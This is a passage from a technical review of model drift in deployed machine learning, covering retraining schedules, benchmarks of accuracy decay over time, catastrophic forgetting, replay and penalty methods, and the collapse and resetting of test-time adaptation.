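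The table gives results for a stream of tissue images from several hospitals. Lamaakal and colleagues chose the cost scale themselves, assigning 12 to a retraining, 1.5 to a return to an earlier version and 0.05 to a label. The last column is the share of already safe steps on which the policy intervened.

| Policy | Total cost | Steps above 20% error | Steps to recover | Unneeded interventions |
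|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 5% |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 82% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 21% |
| Controller without error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 16% |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |

The full controller's result of zero is based only on cases the model answered itself, so it partly reflects work passed to people. Each step in which work is passed to people has an assigned cost of 0.3, and a hospital where specialists' time is expensive might reach a different ranking. Late labels slowed recovery much more than detection. When the label delay rose from 0 to 100 steps, recovery time rose from 54 to 78 steps, while the time to the first alarm rose only from 20 to 21.

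Lamaakal and colleagues compared sudden and gradual drift only on an artificial stream of small images. The controller detected sudden drift after 15 steps and recovered after 58. It detected a slow ramp after 19 steps and recovered after 72. They conclude that gradual drift is mainly a problem of pacing the checks, not of detection. But they start counting the delay when the ramp is already at half strength, so the 19 steps leave out the period when slow drift is hardest to detect.

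The error bound is also loose for small samples. With 64 labels, the largest single request in their settings, their formula gives a margin of about 30 percentage points, so even an error-free sample could not certify an error rate below 20%. That would take at least 170 error-free labels, so the controller would have to pool several requests. Because labels arrive late, the bound covers a window of 1,024 steps that ends 50 steps ago, so it describes conditions that are on average about 560 steps old. If the error is slowly rising, the current rate is higher than the average the bound covers.

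### When retraining is worth its cost

Suppose each retraining costs C and fully restores the model, after which the weekly loss from drift grows by c every week. Retraining every T weeks then costs C/T + cT/2 a week on average, which is lowest at

T = √(2C/c)

If each retraining costs £10,000 and the weekly loss grows by £200 each week, the best interval between retrainings is ten weeks. If the loss grows at a quarter of that speed, the interval doubles. Retraining twice or half as often as the optimum raises the total cost by only 25%, so a rough estimate of the drift is good enough. A fixed schedule works well when drift is steady, but a detector becomes valuable when the speed of drift varies.

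Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compare scheduled updates with drift-triggered ones on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict default on loans issued before 2010 and evaluated it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Their main measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

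Without updates, the average AUC was 0.608. Retraining every year raised it to 0.661 at a cost of 45 units, with each retraining costing five and each recalibration one. A policy that acted only when the applicants had changed enough reached 0.641 with one retraining and two recalibrations. It achieved about 60% of the gain for a reported cost of 12. (At the stated prices those three actions cost seven, so the total probably includes the initial training, which the figure for the model without updates leaves out.)

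This is weak evidence for drift-triggered retraining. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same nine years for which they report results. They did not compare the policy with a single retraining on a fixed date, so the gain may come from retraining itself rather than from the drift signal's timing. The signal compares each year with the previous three, and this moving reference can miss a slow trend. The simulation also assumes that the lender learns the outcomes of one year's loans before the next year begins, although a loan can take years to default.

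Updating too often may also make performance less stable. Recalibrating every year improved the average match between predicted and actual default rates, but performance varied more from year to year than with no updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each recalibration partly fitted the previous year's chance fluctuations. The uncertainty ranges for all the policies overlap, so nine years of data are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

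## Benchmarks on how fast unchanged models lose accuracy

How often a model needs retraining depends on how fast it would lose accuracy if nobody changed it. Researchers measure this by training a model on data up to a certain date and testing it, unchanged, on data from each later period. These benchmarks cover only drift that comes from outside the system, but a single experiment can use data spanning decades.

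### Ageing or a harder test

Suppose a model trained on data up to 2020 is right in 90% of that year's cases and 84% of the cases from 2024. The model may be out of date, or the 2024 cases may be harder. Testing this model on one later period cannot separate the two explanations, so it helps to test a second model, trained on data up to 2024, on the same 2024 cases. If the second model scores 85%, the first model's age accounts for only one of the six lost points.

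Researchers record accuracy in a matrix with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. Accuracy can change along a row because the model has aged or because the test periods differ in difficulty. Comparing models within a column removes the second cause, since older and newer models are scored on the same test. This comparison is fair only if the models had equal amounts of training data. Otherwise, a newer model could score higher because it was trained on more examples.

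Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, meet both conditions. They train a separate language model on each year's web text, using the same amount of text every time. If L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

A year of unusually difficult text raises both terms, so the difference reflects only the mismatch between the two years.

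### A century of portraits

Holzinger and Colletti built drift matrices for three datasets. The matrix for yearbook portraits, where the task is to tell male from female students, has 104 yearly slices. They trained 12 networks from four families. A multilayer perceptron treats the image as a plain list of pixels. A convolutional network detects small local patterns anywhere in the image, and a residual network is a convolutional network with shortcuts that make deeper versions easier to train. A vision transformer compares patches of the image and has few built-in assumptions about space. They also tested nine encoders already trained on large image collections. The encoders' weights stay frozen, and only a simple classifier on top learns the new task.

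The table averages the published results within each family. Decay is accuracy on the cutoff year minus average accuracy on all later years. The last column is not in the study. It divides decay by how far the model's initial accuracy exceeded 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Family | Cutoff year | Later years | Decay (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
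| Convolutional | 90.7% | 77.4% | 13.3 | 33% |
| Residual | 88.7% | 75.6% | 13.1 | 34% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 80.0% | 69.3% | 10.7 | 36% |
| Vision transformer | 72.9% | 63.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
| Frozen pretrained | 71.8% | 62.6% | 9.1 | 42% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that give the best initial accuracy become outdated fastest, while frozen encoders decline more slowly. They support this with maps of the pixels that most affect each decision. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the convolutional network's most influential pixels narrowed to the eyes, while the perceptron's stayed spread over the whole picture, including the background. A detail that clearly distinguishes the sexes in one period may depend on that period's fashions.

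The decay figures fit this account, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that starts at 72% accuracy can lose only 22 points before it does no better than chance, and the frozen encoders lost the largest share of their initial lead over chance. The largest convolutional network lost 13.7 points but still had the highest accuracy on later years, at 79.0%, so someone choosing a model for future use would still choose it.

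The results behind these averages also differ widely by cutoff. Among models trained up to 1944, frozen encoders lost 21.4 points and convolutional networks lost 16.7, the opposite of the overall pattern. Among models trained up to 1978, every type of model did better on later years than on 1978, by 5.3 points for convolutional networks. An unchanged model cannot improve, so the later portraits must have been easier.

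Part of the measured decay also comes from how the results are averaged. The cutoff-year average gives each model equal weight, but models with early cutoffs contribute many more results to the later-year average because more years follow their cutoffs. About three-quarters of the later-year results come from the earlier half of the cutoffs, and those models are weaker because they had the least training data. The families also differ in ways besides architecture, and the smallest convolutional and residual networks declined less than their larger versions.

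### Reviews and scientific abstracts

The other two datasets are text. One has 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the model predicts their star ratings. The other has titles and abstracts posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2000 and 2025, which the model sorts into seven subjects. The table again averages within families. Amazon results are squared errors (lower is better), and arXiv results are AUC values in per cent (higher is better).

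| Family | Reviews: later error | Reviews: rise in error | Abstracts: later AUC | Abstracts: fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | 0.84 | 0.080 | 94.5 | 3.0 |
| Convolutional | 0.87 | 0.095 | 94.8 | 3.1 |
| Recurrent | 0.81 | 0.117 | 95.0 | 3.0 |
| Transformer | 0.80 | 0.092 | 95.0 | 2.9 |
| Frozen pretrained | 1.00 | 0.075 | 91.4 | 4.1 |

On reviews, the recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, had the lowest initial error, but their error rose the most. They were still more accurate on later reviews than the word-average models, which ignore word order. The ranking reversed only when the training data stopped in the first half of 2014, after which the recurrent networks' error averaged 1.10, compared with 0.99 for the word-average models.

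The frozen encoders declined faster on abstracts than the other families did. DeBERTa-v3, one of these encoders, was the steadiest model on reviews but the second least steady of 20 on abstracts, so pretraining evidently protects against decline only on some tasks.

Historical benchmarks can also overstate how much pretraining slows the loss of accuracy, because the encoder may have been pretrained on data from the test period. A company deploying a model today cannot pretrain it on future data. All the text models except the frozen group use features from RoBERTa, a language encoder published in 2019. A classifier with a cutoff of 2008 therefore uses features shaped by text from the following decade, and Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small decline on abstracts to vocabulary that RoBERTa had already learned. Similarly, the image encoders were probably pretrained on many modern photographs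 before being tested on portraits taken after 1944.

### Extrapolating from earlier models

If models change steadily as engineers update them, it might be possible to calculate next year's model from this year's and last year's. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea along with several more cautious ones. Their extrapolation continues the latest change in the weights:

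θ(next) = θ(now) + α · (θ(now) − θ(previous))

where α sets the length of the step. Other methods average the weights of past models or shrink the latest weights slightly towards zero, in the hope of making the model less overconfident. Madaan and colleagues allowed no access to future data, even for choosing settings such as α.

They compared these methods with established ones on four datasets from Wild-Time, a benchmark that Yao, Choi and colleagues published in 2022. In the original Wild-Time tests, accuracy on arXiv papers fell by roughly 20% when the test data came after the training data, and existing robustness methods closed little of that gap. The table gives average accuracy over the following three to ten years, depending on the dataset.

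| Method | Portraits | News headlines | arXiv papers | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Latest model, weights shrunk | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained on all past data | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 92.8% | 70.1% | 43.2% | 18.0% |
| Features that work equally well in all past periods | 90.2% | 68.3% | 39.4% | 30.5% |
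| Average of past models | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolated weights | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |

No method reliably beat the latest model. Two methods beat it on one dataset by at most half a point, which is about as much as results vary between runs. Shrinking the weights made no difference here because tuning set the amount of shrinkage to zero. In a separate test on summarising news from the following two years, shrinking a small language model's weights by about 4% helped slightly, lowering second-year perplexity from 7.66 to 7.59.

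Extrapolation was the worst method on three of the four datasets. To find out why, Madaan and colleagues made an exception to their own rule and chose α using future data. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means a step backwards. One reason is that many settings of a neural network's weights produce the same outputs, so the weights need not change in step with the data. In an artificial test with smooth drift, extrapolation worked well for a linear model, whose weights have only one correct setting, but badly for a neural network.

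The largest model in these tests had 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The study also leaves out methods that take the date as an input, because standard pretrained models have no such input. Its results are therefore not evidence against prospective learning, which can work when drift follows a pattern.

### Language models after their training data end

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard design for measuring this decline in language models in *Mind the Gap*. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control on the same amount of text that included 2018 and 2019, then tested both on articles from those two years. Without the control, a month with longer articles would have looked like a decline in the model's performance. The older model's perplexity was higher than the control's by 6% on one news collection, 16% on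 another and 8% on scientific abstracts. The gap widened month by month, fastest for politics and sport and more slowly for lifestyle topics.

Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in yearly models of web text from 2013 to 2025. Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years. A model trained on the earlier of two years also did worse on text from the later year than the later model did on the earlier text. Deployment always involves the harder direction, from older training data to newer text. Some of the change came from Common Crawl, the archive that supplied the text, rather than from the web itself. The sharpest shift came in 2017, when the archive began to cover many more sites.

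A current model can also score higher on newer test material. Thomas and colleagues asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to answer questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 and to predict citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025. Accuracy rose with the date of the news articles and fell with the date of the papers. The news articles all appeared years before GPT-5.6, so the models' ageing cannot explain the rise. The later questions were probably easier or better covered in the training data.

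Models usually score lower on questions about events after their training data ends. For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated 31,510 questions from news published between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 65% to 51% on true-or-false questions and from 58% to 52% on multiple choice. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4% per year before its training data ended and by 19% per year afterwards, though its decline on true-or-false questions slowed after that point.

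These figures probably overstate the effect of ageing. Dai and colleagues had no control model trained on the later news, and they counted refusals as wrong answers, which helped push one model's true-or-false accuracy down to 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In autumn 2024, they also changed the models that wrote and filtered the questions. Most models' accuracy still declined over time when they were given the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated internal representations, but harder questions could have the same effect.

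*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests models on clinical guidelines and finds that accuracy falls roughly linearly as the guidelines get newer, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. A likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains relatively little text about the last months before the cutoff. *FutureBench* (2026) reports low accuracy on 1,802 questions about events after the cutoff unless the model receives the relevant text.

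Benchmark scores go out of date. Thomas and colleagues measured 19 open models on 12 datasets and used past scores to forecast the next year's. Forecasts based on only the most recent year's score had about a third less error than forecasts based on the average of all past years. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest score was 12 months old rather than one month old.

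### Where the 91% figure comes from

The claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired 32 datasets with four standard model types: a linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, then measured how its error had changed after a random delay. They report degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

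The study suggests that standard models with a good initial fit often lose accuracy even when the data contain no abrupt change. How soon this happens depends on the model. On the same weather data, the linear regression stayed accurate for several years, while the neural network began to fail after about one.

The 91% is not an estimate for deployed systems, because Vela and colleagues did not sample any. Their 32 datasets cover two weather series from Basel, four clinics at one hospital, 15 American airports and 11 company shares. Delays at different airports tend to rise and fall together, as do share prices, so the datasets provide far fewer than 32 independent cases. Vela and colleagues also do not state how large an increase in error counts as degradation, so a slight rise and a doubling may count equally. They did not retrain the simulated models, although many companies would retrain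 theirs.

Some of the failures may be specific to the combination of model and task. A random forest, one of the two tree methods, predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot follow a share price that rises above the prices in that data. An engineer who knew this would probably train the model to predict the change in price instead.

The average error of an unchanged model can change over time only if the distribution of the data changes, so a lasting rise in error means that the distribution has changed, even if a plot doesn't show it. Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from drift, because some models failed on data that looked steady. But in their own results, the errors of some airport and hospital models followed a yearly cycle that was not visible in the original data.

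### Natural and injected drift

Natural drift can be very mild. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) forecasts processor, memory and network use on 301 Alibaba machines. On the last part of the record, an unchanged model's error was only 0.9% higher than before. Miao and colleagues then injected artificial drift, for example by suddenly multiplying the measurements by 1.5, and reported degradation of 5% to 86%.

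The two figures are not quite comparable, because the upper one, 86%, matches how much constant updating reduced the error under one injected shift, rather than how much the shift raised it. That shift was in a second record, which covers containers, the isolated units in which cloud software runs. It raised the unchanged model's error about fourfold, from 0.031 to 0.129. The contrast with natural drift is therefore even larger than the published range suggests, and a method's success on injected drift may be a poor guide to its value in ordinary use.

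The natural record lasts only eight days, so it cannot show how accuracy would change over months. A model whose accuracy declines little can also still be a poor one. On the container data without injected drift, the unchanged model's error was low and stable enough that Miao and colleagues' drift detector never raised an alarm. Yet its error was 0.031, more than twice the 0.014 of a model updated at every step. The unchanged model had either fallen behind before the test began or never fitted the data well. Comparing a model only with its own past would miss this, which is another reason to include a newly trained model.

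### How far robust training protects

Robust training can prevent harm from covariate shift if the training data cover the cases that become common later. The linear weather model is a plausible example, because the seasons return and one day's weather presumably predicts the next much as it did before.

An unchanged model cannot supply an answer that did not exist when its training ended. Lazaridou and colleagues tracked words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The first time such a word appeared in an article, the older model's perplexity was 695, compared with 22 for all words. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word without further training. Larger models declined in the same way, and a smaller model trained on recent data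 could outperform one that was 60% larger but trained without it.

Most tasks lie between these two cases, and for them the benchmarks suggest that the harm can be slowed but not prevented. Choosing newer training data can help at first. When Thomas and colleagues trained a model to classify software flaws, labels from the latest year alone gave 2.6 points higher accuracy in the following year than the same number of labels from all earlier years. That advantage then fades over time. Further training on newer text can raise accuracy even on questions about later events, as it did for five of six models in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), but this requires updating the model. How long a robust model can go without an update varies so much between tasks that an operator has to measure it, by occasionally training a new model and testing both on the same recent cases.

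## Experiments on models that keep learning

Updating a model can restore its accuracy on recent data, but the model may also lose abilities its users still need or become worse at learning anything new. If it trains on its own predictions instead of fresh labels, it can end up less accurate than a model left unchanged. Experiments in continual learning, which train one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, measure these failures and test ways to prevent them.

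### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses many of the same weights for everything it has learned. Training on new data changes those weights to reduce the error on that data, regardless of the effect on earlier abilities. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A standard image network learned the classes two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. Although its training replayed 500 stored images, 1% of the training set, its accuracy on the first four pairs of classes ended an average of 75 percentage points below its peak, and its final accuracy was 34%.

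A network that gives a wrong answer may still hold the information needed for the right one. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide a language model into a body, which turns text into internal representations, and a head, which turns those representations into an answer. They trained small language models on sequences of 5 to 15 text-classification tasks, then froze the body and retrained only the head. After plain sequential training, retraining the head closed about three-quarters of the performance gap to a model trained on all the tasks at once. It closed 96–99% of the gap if the original training had used replay or had made each new version imitate the old one's outputs.

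Much of the apparent forgetting therefore came from a mismatch between the head and the body, which still held the information. But retraining the head requires labelled examples from the old tasks, so an operator who has discarded them cannot make this repair.

### Replay, penalties and separate parameters

Replay works better with a larger store of old examples, called a buffer. In the CIFAR-10 test, increasing the buffer from 500 to 5,000 images raised final accuracy from 34% to 66%. A variant that changes the loss so that new classes interfere less with old ones reached 57% with only 500 images.

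Some operators cannot keep old examples, for reasons of privacy or storage. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires only the old weights and a measure of each weight's importance. Training on the new data minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. To calculate it, the engineer takes the slope of the log-probability of the output with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over the old data. A large Fᵢ means that a small change in the weight would alter the old outputs considerably.

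Suppose the new task's error for one weight is (c/2)(θ − 1)² and the weight's old value was 0. The new data alone would move the weight to 1, but with EWC's penalty the best value is c/(c + λF). The weight moves 10% of the way if λF is nine times c, and 90% of the way if λF is a ninth of c. EWC thus directs learning towards weights that mattered little for earlier tasks.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains such penalties in Bayesian terms: the beliefs formed on earlier tasks serve as the starting point for the next. That is reasonable if the earlier tasks have not changed. If concept drift has made an old answer wrong, the penalty resists changes to the weights that need to change.

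Giving each task its own parameters prevents new training from overwriting old abilities. A progressive network, for example, freezes its existing weights and adds new ones for each task. However, the system keeps growing, and something has to choose the right set of weights for each input.

Slow drift makes that choice difficult because it has no clear boundaries. *LiLib* (2026) predicts how much a drone's radio signal weakens on its way to the ground, using a library of small models, one for each kind of environment. In simulated flights with abrupt changes, the library levelled off at about four models, though the design doesn't limit its size. A suburb that gradually blends into a city could delay the alarm that triggers a new model, or produce extra models for the places in between.

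Concept drift can make it impossible to choose the right module from the input alone. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that turns an operator's request into settings for a computing platform. As prices and workloads drift, the best settings change even if the wording of the request stays the same. The selector therefore also needs the date or the current prices to choose between last year's module and this year's.

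### New products at Bosch

Remembering old cases is most valuable to a model when they still occur alongside new ones. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations keep entering production while earlier ones stay in operation, so the model has to work for both. The sensors produce so much data that storing it all and repeatedly retraining on it is often infeasible.

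Feuerriegel compared continual-learning methods with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the newest data), methods for adapting a model to a new domain, online learning, and a separate model for each configuration. The continual-learning methods predicted better than the alternatives did and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to them. For a factory that can store all its data, they should instead be compared with retraining on everything, and their advantage might be smaller.

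The Bosch data are stronger evidence than a sequence of image classes, because the new tasks come from a real product range. They mainly test whether a model can add new cases without losing old ones that are still valid. A machine whose behaviour changes as it wears out poses a different problem, because its old records may be misleading.

### When old examples mislead

Suppose the probability that a certain kind of borrower defaults rises from 20% to 70%. A model trained on equal numbers of new cases and replayed old ones will estimate 45%, so if it has to choose a label, it will still predict repayment. If it were trained on the new cases alone, it would estimate 70% and predict default, which is now the more likely outcome.

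Many methods fill the buffer by reservoir sampling, which makes this worse because every example seen so far has the same chance of being kept. If a lender receives applications at a steady rate for nine years before a sudden change and one year after it, about 90% of the buffer will be out of date. Ashrafee and colleagues also argue that random replacement removes outdated examples far too slowly.

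The proposed remedy, Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR), checks each class for drift by comparing a separate, fixed image network's uncertainty scores on stored images of the class with its scores on new ones. If the two sets of scores differ enough, AMR replaces all the stored images of that class with newly labelled ones.

Ashrafee and colleagues tested this by bringing back classes the network had already learned, but with heavily distorted images. The distortion changes what a class looks like but not which label is right, so the stored labels stay correct while the stored images stop resembling current cases. The table shows their published accuracies, averaged over five replay methods. "Full retraining" uses every available labelled image of the changed classes.

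| Test | Buffer | No drift | Drift, no response | Drift, AMR | Drift, full retraining | New labels per class, AMR / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two drifts | 500 | 44.2% | 29.8% | 51.5% | 51.4% | 125 / 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10, two drifts | 5,000 | 67.2% | 34.8% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 1,250 / 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100, four drifts | 500 | 16.5% | 9.3% | 13.0% | 17.0% | 10 / 500 |
| CIFAR-100, four drifts | 5,000 | 31.0% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 24.3% | 100 / 500 |

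Drift did more damage with the larger buffer. On CIFAR-10, the drop was 32 points with 5,000 stored images and 14 points with 500. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a network with a small buffer forgets its outdated examples anyway, while a large buffer keeps reinforcing them.

AMR came close to full retraining in three of the four tests. It reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 40 or 50 with a buffer of 500 images, but only by a factor of four or five with a buffer of 5,000, which gave better accuracy. These figures count only the labels for images that refill the buffer. The drift check also needs class labels for the new images, because it compares images within each class.

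The networks that did not respond to drift received no new labels for the changed classes, so AMR's advantage comes from both removing old images and adding new ones. The comparison therefore does not measure the harm done by old examples alone. In one test, AMR was more accurate with drift than without it, probably because the network had a second chance to learn the classes that returned.

All the drifts in the table were sudden. Ashrafee and colleagues identify gradual drift as a weakness of AMR, because a weak or intermittent signal can make it respond too late or too often. Drifted images that go undetected can also enter the buffer and become part of the reference AMR uses to judge later images. Ashrafee and colleagues report that AMR also helped on CLEAR-10, a collection of photographs whose content changes naturally over time.

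### Loss of plasticity

Continual training can also make a network worse at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of photographs from ImageNet. They tested the network on each task straight after training on it, so forgetting could not lower the score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves.

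During such training, more of the network's units stop responding to any input, and its weights grow large. Both changes make further learning less effective. Dohare and colleagues address this with continual backpropagation, which repeatedly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least useful units. A reset unit does not affect the output at first, so resetting it does little immediate harm. Ordinary penalties on large weights also slowed the decline in learning. Ashrafee and colleagues describe a later method, Self-Normalized Resets (2025), which resets only the units it classifies as inactive.

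The theory of tracking error assumes that a learner can follow its target as well after ten years as after one. This may not be true of a deep network that always continues training from its last checkpoint. Retraining from random weights on stored data avoids the problem, but it takes more computation and requires the operator to keep the data. The experiment does not show how fast a deployed model would lose plasticity, because learning 2,000 unrelated tasks requires far more change than most slow drift does.

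Kim and colleagues found a related conflict over much shorter sequences. They measured how clearly the body's representations separated the classes of each task, before and after training. Methods that preserved old tasks better tended to gain less from training on new ones, with an average correlation of −0.74. The correlation was negative in all 150 combinations of model and measurement method, but these are far from independent because they reuse the same ten models. The correlation based on the models' final answers was positive for some models and negative for others.

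### Learning from guesses

Test-time adaptation uses no labels at all. A common method, called Tent, adjusts some of the network's weights to reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. It measures uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c. The entropy is zero if the model is certain and highest if it considers every class equally likely.

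With two classes, the effect of one update is easy to calculate. Let z be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the first class. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p·(1 − p), so a gradient step of size h on z changes it by

h · z · p · (1 − p)

This has the same sign as z, so each step moves the prediction further from 50%. A 60% prediction of "dog" moves towards 100% whether or not the image shows a dog.

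Adaptation helps at first if most of the model's guesses are right. But the model uses the same weights for every image, so an update that raises the score for "dog" on one image can raise it on others. More images then receive that label, and later updates reinforce it. A model that predicts "dog" with complete certainty for every image has zero entropy, the best possible score, so the failure can't be detected from the objective. Researchers call this model collapse, a term they also use for generative models.

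*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to test how many methods eventually fail this way. Each image has two kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise. From image to image, one gradually strengthens while the other fades. A run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the previous standard test. Press and colleagues chose the distortions to keep an unadapted network's accuracy nearly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2% depending on the difficulty level. A model that falls below that accuracy has therefore been harmed by its own adaptation, not by harder images.

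The table gives average accuracy for an image network called ResNet-50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed normalisation only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA (restores 0.1% of weights at every step) | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA (ignores uncertain and repetitive predictions) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
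| EATA (ETA with a penalty on leaving the original weights) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images and otherwise adapts like ETA. It beat every more elaborate method in the table. EATA was the only earlier learning method that stayed above the unadapted ResNet-50 at every level. With a vision transformer at the medium level, however, EATA scored 38.5%, below the 42.0% without adaptation and the 50.2% for RDumb.

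The second row shows that a model can adapt without accumulating errors. The method recalculates the average and spread of the network's internal signals for each batch and then discards them, so a bad batch cannot affect later ones. It gains less than RDumb but needs no resets. Drift in the other methods comes from carrying changes forward without any outside check on whether they were right.

The older test was too short to reveal some of these failures. On its sequence, which was a tenth as long, ETA looked stable and reached 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. A method can therefore pass a short trial and later fail completely.

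### When and where to reset

A full reset discards useful learning along with the errors. It may also come too late to prevent a collapse, or interrupt a model that is adapting well. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's predictions to decide when to reset and how much.

For each batch, the method averages the model's raw class scores, converts the result to probabilities and calculates how concentrated these are on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its own moving average, the method resets part of the network, starting with the layers closest to the output because errors from wrong labels tend to appear there first. It resets more layers if the excess is larger. With 15 layers and a reset share of 50%, for example, it resets the last eight. A penalty similar to EWC's then pulls the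 important weights towards values averaged over earlier adaptation, which recovers some of what the reset removed.

Lim and colleagues tested this on Press and colleagues' benchmark. ROID, one of the methods they started from, continually mixes some of the original weights back into the model.

| Starting method | Resets | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | None | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
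| ETA | Every 1,000 batches | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA | Adaptive and partial | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | None | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID | Every 1,000 batches | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID | Adaptive and partial | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 44% is a relative increase, from 15.4% to 22.2% at the hard level, or 6.8 points. At the other levels, the adaptive method beat regular resets by two or three points. Lim and colleagues chose the adaptive method's settings using a small part of the hard data, which may have favoured it at that level.

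Both the timing and the extent of the resets contributed. On one hard sequence, the full method scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when resets came at fixed intervals and 16.0% when every reset restored the whole network. Partial resets help more clearly when conditions recur. In a test that repeated the same four distortions 20 times, ROID with full resets scored 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With adaptive, partial resets, it improved from 35.7% to 43.0%.

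Resets do not have to be timed exactly. Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold, which caused more resets when nothing was wrong, and accuracy improved. A batch with unusually concentrated predictions is a poor basis for an update even if the model is working well, so interrupting the update does little harm.

Resetting a model helps only if its original weights are still good enough to use. They are in these tests, because the distortions change how an image looks but not what it shows, but they might not be under concept drift. Better original weights can also help more than adaptation. An unadapted vision transformer scored 54.9% at the easy level, higher than any ResNet-50 in the table, though only 14.8% at the hard level.

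### Repeated updates to language models

The risk of forgetting in language models depends on the kind of training. According to Hou and colleagues, researchers have continued the general training of models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text with almost no loss of performance on the original text. They raised the learning rate again at the start and mixed a small amount of the old text into the new. Fine-tuning on a series of narrower tasks does more harm. In models with one to seven billion parameters, it reduced knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger models lost more. It can also weaken safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

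The source of the training examples also affects how much a model changes. Fine-tuning on text written by people or other models can change a model's existing behaviour a lot. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own attempts after a person, a program or another model has scored them. Hou and colleagues report that this tends to cause less forgetting. On-policy training differs from test-time adaptation on the model's own guesses mainly because the scores add outside information.

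Drift can still build up when each update is limited, if the limit is measured from a reference point that moves. *STABLE* (2026), for example, measures how far the weights have moved since the previous task and pulls them back harder when that distance exceeds a set limit.

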